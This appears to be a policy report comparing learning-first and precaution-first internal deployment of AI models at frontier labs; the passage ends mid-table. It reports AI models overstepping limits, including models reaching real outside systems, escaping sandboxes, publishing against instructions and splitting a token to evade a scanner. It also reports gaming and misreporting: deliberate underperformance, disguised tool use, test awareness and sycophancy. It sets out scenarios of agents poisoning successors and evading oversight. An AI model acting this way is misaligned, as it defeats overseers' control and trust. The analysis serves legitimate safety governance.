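# Learning-first and precaution-first internal deployment at frontier AI labs

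## What internal deployment is and what the two orders are

Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI model it developed for real work inside the company. It matters most at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their employees usually work with a new model before anyone outside can. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), which came out six weeks later.

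Such use calls for controls, which are rules or technical measures that limit what a model or its users can do, or that detect and stop harm. Labs and their critics disagree about when to set them. In the precaution-first order, a lab sets and checks its controls before staff use the model. In the learning-first order, it starts under provisional controls and writes the lasting ones from what it observes. Defining either order exactly requires knowing when "use" begins, which is harder to determine than it seems.

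### The stages of a model's life

A lab trains a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. During training, the lab saves copies of the model called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"), which can be usable well before training ends. Staff also test the model during training by giving it tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, so that the lab knows about them before it decides who may use the model.

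A pilot follows, in which a small group tries the model on real tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes part of one. During alpha testing of that coding model, a researcher wanted to know how much more work it got done per turn. The model wrote a few simple text-matching classifiers, ran them over all the session logs and produced a report.

After the pilot, the lab opens the model to staff in general, often as an agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor or a browser. Many of these staff build AI, so broad use gradually becomes the next stage, in which the model helps build its successor by writing training code, running experiments or generating data. The last stage is external deployment, when the lab makes the model available to customers or the public.

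*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may keep a model internal for its entire lifetime. One example is an OpenAI model that was among those that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) described it as an internal-only research prototype that the company never meant to release.

### Where the borders blur

Training and internal use can overlap. OpenAI wrote that the GPT-5.3-Codex team used early versions of the model to debug its own training, manage its own deployment and diagnose test results. Those versions were doing engineering work before the final model existed. A rule that takes effect "when training is complete" would not have covered them, and neither would a review of only the final version.

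Anthropic's cybersecurity tests also show how the line between testing and use can blur. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, a model reached the internet and got into an outside organisation's real systems, with three organisations affected in total. By the list of stages, these models were still in testing, but the effects were those of an uncontrolled deployment. Meta has also reported a model hacking real systems during pre-deployment tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging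 Face breach* (2026).

The Codex case implies that a lab that wants its controls ready before internal use must have them ready earlier, by the first checkpoint that does real work. The capture-the-flag case shows that testing also needs controls, even though labs test a model to find out which controls it needs. Anthropic concluded that labs must increasingly hold test environments to the same security standard as any other system their models run in.

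### What counts as internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words but adds that the system must be working and producing value, which excludes tools still under development.

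Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to the word "exclusively" in that definition because it means a model no longer counts as internally deployed once it is released publicly, even if it still writes the lab's training code. They look instead at whether the model does "privileged tasks", which materially shape the developer's research, development or infrastructure. For models that only the developer can use, they prefer the term "unreleased models".

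The objection seems right, at least for present purposes. An agent with write access to a training pipeline is no less hazardous because customers can also chat with it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI risk, has taken a similar approach. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI company by company, on a schedule that does not depend on public releases.

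But the privileged-task definition is narrow in another respect, since it leaves out ordinary office work, and an agent that drafts contracts or answers email can also leak or delete things. The working definition here is therefore the broad one: use of a model by its developer for real work inside the company, as distinct from training it or testing it. A model that grades another model's exam is at work. A model sitting the exam is not. (Statutes have definitions of their own, with their own gaps.)

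The period before release still deserves special attention because the lab's own staff and systems are then the main source of evidence about how the model behaves.

### How internal use differs from public use

Kwon and Casper sort the differences into configuration, access and applications. Configuration is how the lab sets up the model. Public versions are trained to refuse harmful requests and have content filters and usage limits. Staff may also run a reduced-safeguard model, which has refusals, filters or monitoring weakened or switched off, usually for research or testing.

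Labs can reduce safeguards in more than one way. A "helpful-only" model is deliberately not trained to refuse, so it complies with any request. In the capture-the-flag tests, Anthropic kept the models' safety training, so they might still refuse some requests, but left off the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse.

Configuration also covers what the model can reach. Stix and colleagues distinguish three kinds of permission:

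- Access: the model can read company code, research and perhaps the design of the lab's own security measures.
- Write: it can produce new material, such as the code that will train future models.
- Execute: it can act without a person in between, for example by committing its code to the company's repository or changing a dataset.

A public chatbot ordinarily has none of these on the developer's own servers. An internal research agent might have all of them.

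Access, as Kwon and Casper use the term, concerns who uses the model. Outside customers reach it through a metered and logged interface, while employees may be able to rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every request) or connect the model to other internal tools. Internal users can be the whole company, a few teams or only the leadership. They can also include other AI systems, as when one agent calls another with little human oversight.

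Internal applications also carry higher stakes. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. An error in the code that trains the next model can pass into every product built on that model, while an error in an outside customer's code mostly harms that customer.

Labs have reasons to run models internally with fewer safeguards. The users are known employees, the company controls the environment, and unrestricted versions are more useful for research. But Stix and colleagues argue that labs are under pressure to weaken safeguards because they often reduce capability, and that labs have less reason to fix faults customers will never encounter, since those faults are less likely to hurt their reputation. They were partly guessing when they wrote this in April 2025, and they acknowledged how little the labs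 had published. The labs' later disclosures have confirmed much of what they described, including the use of versions with reduced safeguards and of agents working on internal systems.

Outsiders also see less of a model that is only deployed internally. A flaw in a public model leads to user complaints, press coverage and independent research. Without these, a lab that wants to learn from internal use has to notice nearly all of the problems itself.

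### Kinds of control

Controls can prevent harm, detect it, or correct it afterwards. In each case, having a written rule is different from having a working technical measure. The examples below are simplified.

| Job | Written rule | Technical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Agents may not open customer data unsupervised | Account permissions that deny agents the database |
| Detect | Staff must report strange behaviour to a named team | Software that scans session transcripts |
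| Correct | A planned response to each kind of bad behaviour | Shutting the model off, or retraining it |

The capture-the-flag tests show that a rule can exist without a measure to enforce it. The prompt included "no internet access", but the network did not enforce it. The staff involved believed they had a preventive control when they had only a written rule. Charnock and colleagues distinguish rules from measures in their list of what labs should disclose, with prohibited uses listed under governance, and monitors and other technical protections under safety mitigations.

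A control can exist and still work badly, so to "check" one means at least to try to defeat it. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Labs often use detection and correction together. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an automated pipeline to review session transcripts, and it adjusted the training several times in response to bad behaviour in early versions. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. Neither response undoes what has already happened, and reviewing a transcript after the session cannot stop an agent halfway through a destructive command. Learning-first deployment still depends on both detection and correction, because a lab can only learn from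 problems it detects.

### The two orders

Under the precaution-first order, a lab sets its controls and checks them before internal use starts. Under the learning-first order, it starts internal use under provisional controls and sets lasting ones based on what it learns from that use. This report uses both labels to classify practices and arguments, without implying praise or blame.

The two orders are best told apart by what happens when a control is not ready, since both start with some controls and allow changes later. If the model has to wait, the lab is being precaution-first about that control. That requirement is a gate, a condition a model must meet before it moves to the next stage of use. If staff go ahead with a stopgap and plan to improve it as they watch, the lab is being learning-first. A lab that begins with no controls and no plan to study the results is following neither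 order.

Anthropic moved from learning-first toward precaution-first deployment with Mythos Preview. Before that model, the company let staff use a snapshot as soon as evaluations during training suggested that it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour testing window and kept the model out of its internal agent tools until research leadership had reviewed the findings. The older practice already included a check, so the change was one of degree, but the new check was specifically for use in those tools.

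It makes sense to apply the test control by control, because a lab can be precautionary about one thing and learn its way to another. Weight security is the usual candidate for precaution, since nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model. Anthropic puts significant additional security around the systems that hold its models' weights, and keeps them separate from the sandbox machines on which it tests its agents. Permissions for coding agents went the other way. As Mythos Preview proved reliable in testing and early use, staff often gave it "greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier models, in the words of the card as quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post about it. (An affordance is anything in its surroundings that a model can use to act.)

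Staged access, which widens a model's users, tools or permissions step by step with a check between steps, can serve either order. It is precaution-first if the lab writes down the requirements for each step in advance and holds the model back until it meets them, and learning-first if the lab chooses the next step and its controls based on how the last one went.

Learning-first deployment resembles public releases, which labs often stage so that they can study how people use a system and fit the safeguards to it. The internal counterpart of a staged release is "dogfooding", the software industry's word for using one's own product before selling it. Stix and colleagues criticize this as a way of finding security holes only after something has failed. METR's Lawrence Chan gave an early statement of the precautionary view in *AI Models Can Be Dangerous Before Public Deployment* (2025), pointing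 out that society requires strong security of pathogen researchers and nuclear developers long before they deploy anything.

### Two questions that order does not settle

The order a lab follows doesn't determine how strict its controls are, though the two are easy to confuse. A precaution-first lab could settle all its controls in advance and still be lax, if they amounted to a one-page policy and a monitor it had tested against a few obvious cases. A learning-first lab could begin with five users, no network connection and a person approving every command, then loosen or tighten each limit according to what it saw. On day one, the learning-first lab would be much stricter. Anthropic's 24-hour window was precaution-first in form, but Anthropic called the exercise a "coarse go/no-go check". Someone who thinks a lab's controls are too weak may therefore not object to when the lab set them.

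Neither order addresses whether the lab should build the model at all, since both assume the model exists or is in training. If a precaution-first lab's controls fail their checks, staff cannot use the model, but its weights are still on the company's servers, where someone could steal them. Chan adds that an agent could try to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company during training, before the question of internal use comes up.

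## The case for learning from use before controls are fixed

The case for starting internal use early rests on five premises:

1. Some failures appear only when people use a model for real work.
2. Employees are a small and known group, and the lab can reach all of them.
3. Harms at this stage are small, and the lab can correct them.
4. Controls written without experience miss the real failures and block harmless work.
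5. The lab will act on what it learns.

The argument depends most on the last of these, because a lab that sees its staff run into problems and changes nothing takes the risk without getting the benefit.

### Where the idea comes from

Dogfooding is much older than AI agents, and Microsoft staff were using the word by the late 1980s. An engineer who has to use a half-finished email program all day finds faults that a tester with a checklist would miss, and has a strong motive to get them fixed.

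OpenAI applied a related idea to public releases in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, with about 124 million weights. Two larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI published the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

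OpenAI later made this a standing policy, called iterative deployment, of releasing gradually stronger models and learning from each. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science, "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". Another OpenAI passage, quoted in the discussion of the forum post *On OpenAI's safety and alignment philosophy*, gives two reasons for the policy: gradual releases let the world get used to the technology, and real use shows OpenAI which threats its next safety measures must address.

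GPT-2's staged release and the doctrine that followed both concerned release to the public. The first of OpenAI's reasons does not apply inside a company, because the public cannot get used to a model it has never heard of. The only remaining reason is the feedback the lab gets. However, the lab can also record every session and cut off access, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2 once people had downloaded the weights.

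Dogfooding has always been internal, but using it to test AI agents changes who can be harmed. A bad email program mostly annoys the people who agreed to try it, while an agent that can write to shared systems can harm colleagues who didn't agree to try it and people outside the lab.

OpenAI now applies the term "iterative deployment" to internal use as well. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) credits the practice with catching faults in a model in limited use inside the company.

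### Failures that appear only in real work

OpenAI built that model to work unattended for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way out. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company noticed it during monitored internal use, paused access, rebuilt the safeguards and restored limited access.

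This supports the premise less clearly than it seems to, because neither of the two cases OpenAI describes at length looks much like an employee's ordinary work. One happened during an internal evaluation, and in the other the model tried to take other AI systems' privately submitted solutions from an evaluation system. The failures may have appeared because the runs were long and the surroundings were real, and a lab could in principle build a test with both features.

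Tests that a model does not recognise as tests are harder to build. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read transcripts of the model's sessions and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every conventional test suite as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

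A model that can spot a test when asked may not behave differently in one. But the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for "metagaming", or reasoning about how it is being overseen. They found it in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as scheming or cheating on a task, and in 0.12% of real conversations.

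Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests. In an example from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, testers asked OpenAI's o3 to grade a transcript in which it had deliberately done badly on another test. They told o3 that discovery of this would stop its deployment. Sometimes o3 answered honestly only because it had worked out that it was being tested. Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo later gave test awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

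### Simulating a deployment instead

If the problem with tests is that they look like tests, a lab could build them from real work. OpenAI has tried this with a method called deployment simulation, which it announced in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*.

The method replays old conversations with a new model. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in service, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders with fixed instructions measure how often each known kind occurs, which gives the forecast rate. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

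Williams and colleagues tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of a tool, before they looked at the real rates. Across the releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or about 7. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least 1.5 times between models, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the simulation was right about the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

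But the simulation did not beat a much cruder method. Overall, it was no more accurate for GPT-5.4 than simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. It did better mainly where the rates had moved, as the counts for GPT-5.4 show:

| Change in the real rate | Simulation beat the difficult prompts | Simulation beat the previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 times | 2 of 5 categories | 3 of 9 categories |
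| 1.5 times or more | 4 of 4 categories | 8 of 11 categories |
| All | 6 of 9 categories | 11 of 20 categories |

A lab most needs to know about large changes, so this is a real advantage. But the lab cannot tell beforehand which rates will change, and OpenAI concedes that even occasional large errors make an alarming forecast hard to trust.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which they think better engineering can reduce. But the audit, run in hindsight on GPT-5.1, where calculator hacking first appeared, would have found the problem before release.

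The method also largely dealt with test recognition. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

#### Replaying employees' coding sessions

Internal use is harder to replay because agents act on files and networks that keep changing. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the responses of the agent's tools.

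The researchers began with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4, and replayed them with GPT-5.5. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. To check realism, the researchers gave a third model pairs of real and simulated sessions and had it pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had them, which is close to guessing.

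The replay indicated that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. A learning-first lab hopes to get this kind of warning from a pilot, and the replay method can provide it before any employee has used the new model. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misalignment roughly matched the real ones. This is evidence that the simulator is realistic, but weaker evidence that its forecasts for a new model are accurate.

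#### What real use still adds

Finding very rare failures is not a good reason to prefer real use, because a small pilot is worse at it than a large replay. If a failure occurs independently in a share *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, replaying a million of them gives a chance of roughly 10%. A pilot in which 200 employees each run 20 sessions a day for ten working days produces 40,000 sessions and a chance of about 0.4%. OpenAI says that even its replay could not be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

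Labs learn more from real use than from simulation when a model can do something new. The replayed conversations all began with an older model, and people ask more of a stronger one. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method can handle a sudden change in what models can do. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, took about an hour to find a weakness in the company's real sandbox. A simulated network would probably not have contained that weakness, because the model generating the network's responses would have had to invent it.

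OpenAI continues to use both methods. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) presents fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and discusses whether their results carry over to real use and whether models recognise the tests. It groups deployment simulation with monitoring of training and internal use as ways to understand how a model behaves. It treats adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to provoke bad behaviour, as a stress test. OpenAI believes each approach has its own blind spots.

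The premise therefore holds in a narrower form. A lab can learn a good deal about a new model without deploying it, and still needs real use mostly to learn how the model behaves when it uses new abilities on real systems. This is also when real use is most dangerous.

### A small group within reach

OpenAI could pause its long-running model because it knew who was using it. A lab can also tell its employees what to watch for, ask them afterwards what happened, and keep full records. OpenAI could run the Codex replay only because it had kept the sessions and the state of the code in each.

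But even a few users can affect many people. An employee's agent may have access to the internet or to systems that the whole company relies on. At a large lab, "staff" can also mean thousands of people with several agents each. The best reply is that a lab can restrict what each person's agents may access in a small pilot group, but the safety then comes more from the restrictions than from the group's size.

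Employees are also unusual users. They know the technology well and mostly use it to write code, so what a lab learns from them may not carry over to the public. Williams and colleagues give some idea of how much such a mismatch can increase error. When they replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead of recent ChatGPT traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This objection has little force for internal controls, which will govern the employees' own use, so the learning-first argument is stronger here than it was for public releases.

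### Small and correctable harms

One of OpenAI's two cases shows how correction can fail even when the lab reacts quickly. Its long-running model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions, got around the sandbox and published its method.

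OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, so OpenAI could not withdraw the idea even though it could still change its model's behaviour. Six later record submissions cite the closed submission, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was trying out on the same contest.

The leak did little harm because it revealed a better schedule for one of the settings used in training. If the model had posted customer data, closing the submission would have come just as late. A defender of early use can answer that the lab chooses what a new model can access, and so can keep the stakes low until it knows more. But in this case the sandbox was supposed to do that. The answer works only if the lab has tried hard to break its own sandbox beforehand, so even a learning-first lab has to be precaution-first about containment. The objection is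 even more serious for irreversible harms, which the next section discusses.

### Controls written without experience

Before the pause, OpenAI's safeguards mostly judged one action at a time. In the case of the private solutions, a scanner blocked a command because it contained an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. To get past the scanner, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the command ran, steps that could each look acceptable alone. It stated this purpose openly, both to the user and in its reasoning.

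OpenAI then built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. It also found that its models got worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept them aligned for longer. The decline in retention is good evidence for the premise, because it is hard to see how someone drafting rules in advance would have predicted it.

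There is less evidence that controls written in advance block harmless work. OpenAI's new safeguards interrupted users more than necessary, but the company wrote them after the incidents, made them conservative on purpose, and has been adjusting them since. This suggests that a lab reduces false alarms by running a control and adjusting it, regardless of when the control was written.

Critics can fairly say that the main failure was foreseeable without a pilot. Researchers had long predicted that capable systems would get around restrictions to finish a task. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* (2026), calls it "the most classic alignment failure of all". Still, a lab can know that a model may try to get past a scanner without knowing that this particular scanner misses a token split in two. Someone has to find the gap, but it need not be an employee at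 work, as David Rein's attacks on Anthropic's monitoring showed. Labs do need experience with their controls, and they can get part of it by attacking them before use begins.

A lab's findings can also go out of date. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour rates over time and found that they typically varied more within a single model's release than they changed from one release to the next. They caution that OpenAI was changing system prompts and other settings during those periods, which may explain some of the variation within releases. Either way, controls that a lab sets after a two-week pilot may not fit the same model three months later.

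### Whether the lab acts on what it learns

OpenAI's pause supports the learning-first view, since the lab saw a problem, stopped and made changes. The evidence that the changes worked is weaker. OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This test is limited because safeguards designed around particular failures should do well on those failures. The better evidence is that OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, though that is a short period.

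Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing and publishing the details, but argues that companies now expect misaligned models and respond only when the misalignment interferes with a planned deployment. On this view, OpenAI contained the model without correcting its misalignment. OpenAI could reply that it also trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions, and that a monitor is useful whether or not the training worked. But a lab that mainly learns how to keep using a model may be slow to conclude that it should stop.

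Two public launches show how this can go wrong. In early 2023 Google asked its employees to try Bard, its planned answer to ChatGPT, and in March it opened Bard to the public, calling it an experiment. Bloomberg reported in April that one employee had called Bard a pathological liar, another had found that its scuba-diving advice could get people killed, and a third had asked colleagues not to launch it. Bloomberg also reported that Jen Gennai, who led the company's responsible-innovation group, had overruled members of her team who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai said that a group of senior leaders had made the decision and had considered a limited experimental launch appropriate.

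In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The forum post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* blames training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also names those ratings as one likely cause. It says that before launch, the standard tests looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

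In both cases, trial use let people inside the company notice the fault before the public did. But it was not clear beforehand how much their doubts should count. OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' unease against good scores, and Google had employees' warnings to consider while it was rushing to respond to ChatGPT. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

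A lab deciding about internal use has no launch date to meet, but a pause takes a useful tool away from its own researchers, and the people deciding may use it themselves. Customers also won't complain loudly enough to force a decision, as they did with GPT-4o.

Trial use therefore protects people only if someone has said in advance which result would halt the rollout. A lab might decide, for example, that any escape from the sandbox suspends all use until the security team has fixed the flaw, and name the one person who can lift the suspension. OpenAI mentions no such rule in its account of its long-running model, so the pause seems to have depended on the judgement of whoever was in charge at the time. Deployment simulation also makes a numerical rule possible, such as a maximum rate at which a model may bypass restrictions, but Williams and colleagues say only that their estimates can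 inform the decision to release. If a rule is in place, an employee who sees the model break out can cite it instead of having to persuade colleagues who want to keep working.

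## The case for fixing controls before use

People who want controls in place before internal use argue that a model can do serious damage before its developer releases it, and that some of this damage is permanent. A lab that pauses a misbehaving model can prevent further harm, but it cannot recall a stolen copy or undo what the model has already done to its successor's training. They also argue that much of the damage falls on outsiders who know nothing about the model and never agreed to the risk, that controls become harder to add once staff depend on a model, and that labs already know enough to write useful ones. The case needs this last claim because the others are reasons to worry but don't show what a lab should do.

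### Harm from a model that nobody has released

METR's January 2025 essay, *AI Models Can Be Dangerous Before Public Deployment*, argues that an AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal it, staff may misuse it, or it may pursue unintended goals. The essay contrasts AI with cars, which carmakers crash-test before sale because the main danger is to buyers.

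Someone who gets into the systems that hold a model's weights, such as a foreign intelligence service or a lab employee working for one, can copy the model, train away its refusals and run it without the developer's monitoring. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, add that the thief could use the copy to automate AI research. But they mostly set aside theft by outsiders, because an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and may be harder. Their point about difficulty is fair, but thieves have more reason to take a model that they cannot buy access to, and a lab that plans to finish securing the weights in time for the launch leaves them exposed until then.

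Staff can misuse a model without breaking in. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee who controls the system prompt could instruct the model always to act in that employee's interest. They cite xAI's Grok 3, a public model whose system prompt reportedly included, for a time, an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. That instruction came to light in a public product, but a similar one in an internal model might not. A dishonest employee could also tamper with the next model's training data to plant a hidden loyalty that later models inherit.

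One of the report's two main scenarios extends this to a company's leaders. An executive and a few trusted researchers have sole access to a new model and use it to speed up AI research. Because the gains come from better software, the company does not need new data centres, and outsiders see nothing unusual. The group then has the equivalent of a huge expert workforce, which it could use for mass persuasion, cyberattacks or taking over automated military systems. AI agents could replace the many people whose cooperation a traditional coup needs, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan.

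This scenario requires models far more capable than those of 2025 and coworkers who notice nothing. It also shows a limit of precaution, since rules do little to restrain a chief executive who wrote them. Stix and colleagues therefore want an independent board to decide who may use a model.

#### When the model itself is the danger

Misalignment, a mismatch between a model's goals and its developer's intentions, can cause harm even if every employee is honest. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, notes in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that labs use their models to write security-critical code. A misaligned agent could leave a gap in the code meant to contain it and use that gap later.

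A misaligned agent could also influence the model that replaces it. The accounts by Stix and colleagues and by Delaney and colleagues suggest four steps:

1. The lab puts a misaligned model to work on AI research without knowing that it is misaligned.
2. The model alters something that shapes its successor, such as synthetic training data, the training code or an AI grader that scores answers.
3. The successor picks up the same goals, and passes tests that its predecessor helped to build.
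4. Because the successor is more capable, staff give it more work and wider permissions.

This is the core of the report's other main scenario, loss of control through automated AI research. Stix and colleagues imagine a model with the broad mission of improving AI research. It cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it more freedom. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow it down, and it quietly works around one. The workaround succeeds, which rewards the behaviour, and over many rounds the model comes to seek resources and avoid oversight routinely. Much of the scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, develops during use. A test before use might have found little, so even in this scenario testing only at the start would not be enough.

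The report also calculates how fast this could go. It assumes that AI training methods become three times as efficient each year, so that the same performance needs a third of the computing power. If a model raised that yearly gain to ninefold, efficiency would triple in six months (9^½ = 3), and the lab would make a year's progress in half the time. The ninefold figure is hypothetical, but any such speed-up gives a lab less time to study each model before the next one replaces it. This is a particular problem for a lab that plans to base its controls on what it observes.

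Sceptics can reply that all this concerns future models. According to miclchen's summary in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes a threat that arises only if a model is working on AI research, highly capable, misaligned and inclined to scheme, all at once. Labs openly say that they use models for AI research. Misalignment and scheming are hard to confirm or rule out, because a scheming model would try to hide them.

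The argument for precaution does not depend on the whole scenario, though. Theft and misuse by staff can happen even if the models are aligned. Models can also do real damage well short of escaping human control, as when an internal-only OpenAI prototype took part in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

### Lasting harm to people who never agreed to it

Chan writes in a footnote that if a lab stops using a model, the risks from its use stop but the risk of theft remains, which complicates the claim about permanence. Taken strictly, this counts against a gate before internal use, because the gate does nothing about theft unless the lab also secures the weights.

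Chan wants labs to secure their weights before they develop more powerful models, and not to develop models that their safeguards cannot handle. Internal use also adds lasting risks. Code that an agent has written stays in the training pipeline after staff revoke the agent's access, and a successor trained on poisoned data stays affected until somebody finds the problem and retrains it. Most mistakes are easier to reverse. Staff can restore a deleted file from a backup, for example. The risk of lasting harm is therefore a strong reason for precaution with weights and training systems, but a weak one with an agent that sorts bug reports.

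The complaint about consent is that labs build models in secret and announce them at release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public heard of it, and future models may stay hidden for longer. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 interview study, asked researchers what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. One thought a lab would keep its strongest model and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it.

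But a lab can set strict controls early and tell nobody about them. Full disclosure also has drawbacks. Chan concedes that secrecy gives a model some protection, and Delaney and colleagues want regulators to receive details of safeguards against insiders in confidence, because a dishonest employee could exploit those details.

Other industries deal with this by having a regulator decide on the public's behalf. In the United States, for example, the aviation regulator must be satisfied before a test flight that it will not endanger people who live near the airfield. For AI, Stix and colleagues propose that labs give selected government agencies a system card, describing a model's abilities and safety work, before internal use begins. The public would get only an outline, partly to avoid fuelling a race between companies. This is a weak form of consent, but it gives someone outside the company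 a chance to object before use begins. A learning-first lab would have only provisional controls to show that person.

### Adding controls after people depend on the model

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a dilemma in controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so much depends on it that it is hard to change. Something similar could happen inside a lab within weeks, as staff build a model into their routines, connect other tools to it and plan projects around its output.

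Withdrawing a model that writes most of a company's code would stop much of the company's work, so managers would have a strong reason to call a problem minor. OpenAI did pause its long-running model, but that model was in limited use. A lab can reduce its dependence on a new model by keeping the previous one running as a fallback.

Little direct evidence shows how quickly dependence grows, so this part of the case rests mostly on analogy and common sense. Starting with heavy controls also carries the risk that people will circumvent them. Laboratory workers sometimes do this when they find safeguards needlessly burdensome, and programmers may well do the same. Delaying use also has drawbacks, which a later section discusses.

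### Pathogens, chemicals and reactors

The claim that labs know enough to act in advance rests partly on comparisons with older hazardous fields. Adler compares an unreleased model to a pathogen in a laboratory. He writes that a carmaker can test a faulty prototype on its own grounds without hurting anyone outside, but a pathogen can leak. A commenter on his post preferred a comparison to test planes, which can also damage their surroundings.

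Stix and colleagues reviewed how American rules treat several hazardous products before they go on sale:

| Product | Requirement before work starts | Limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
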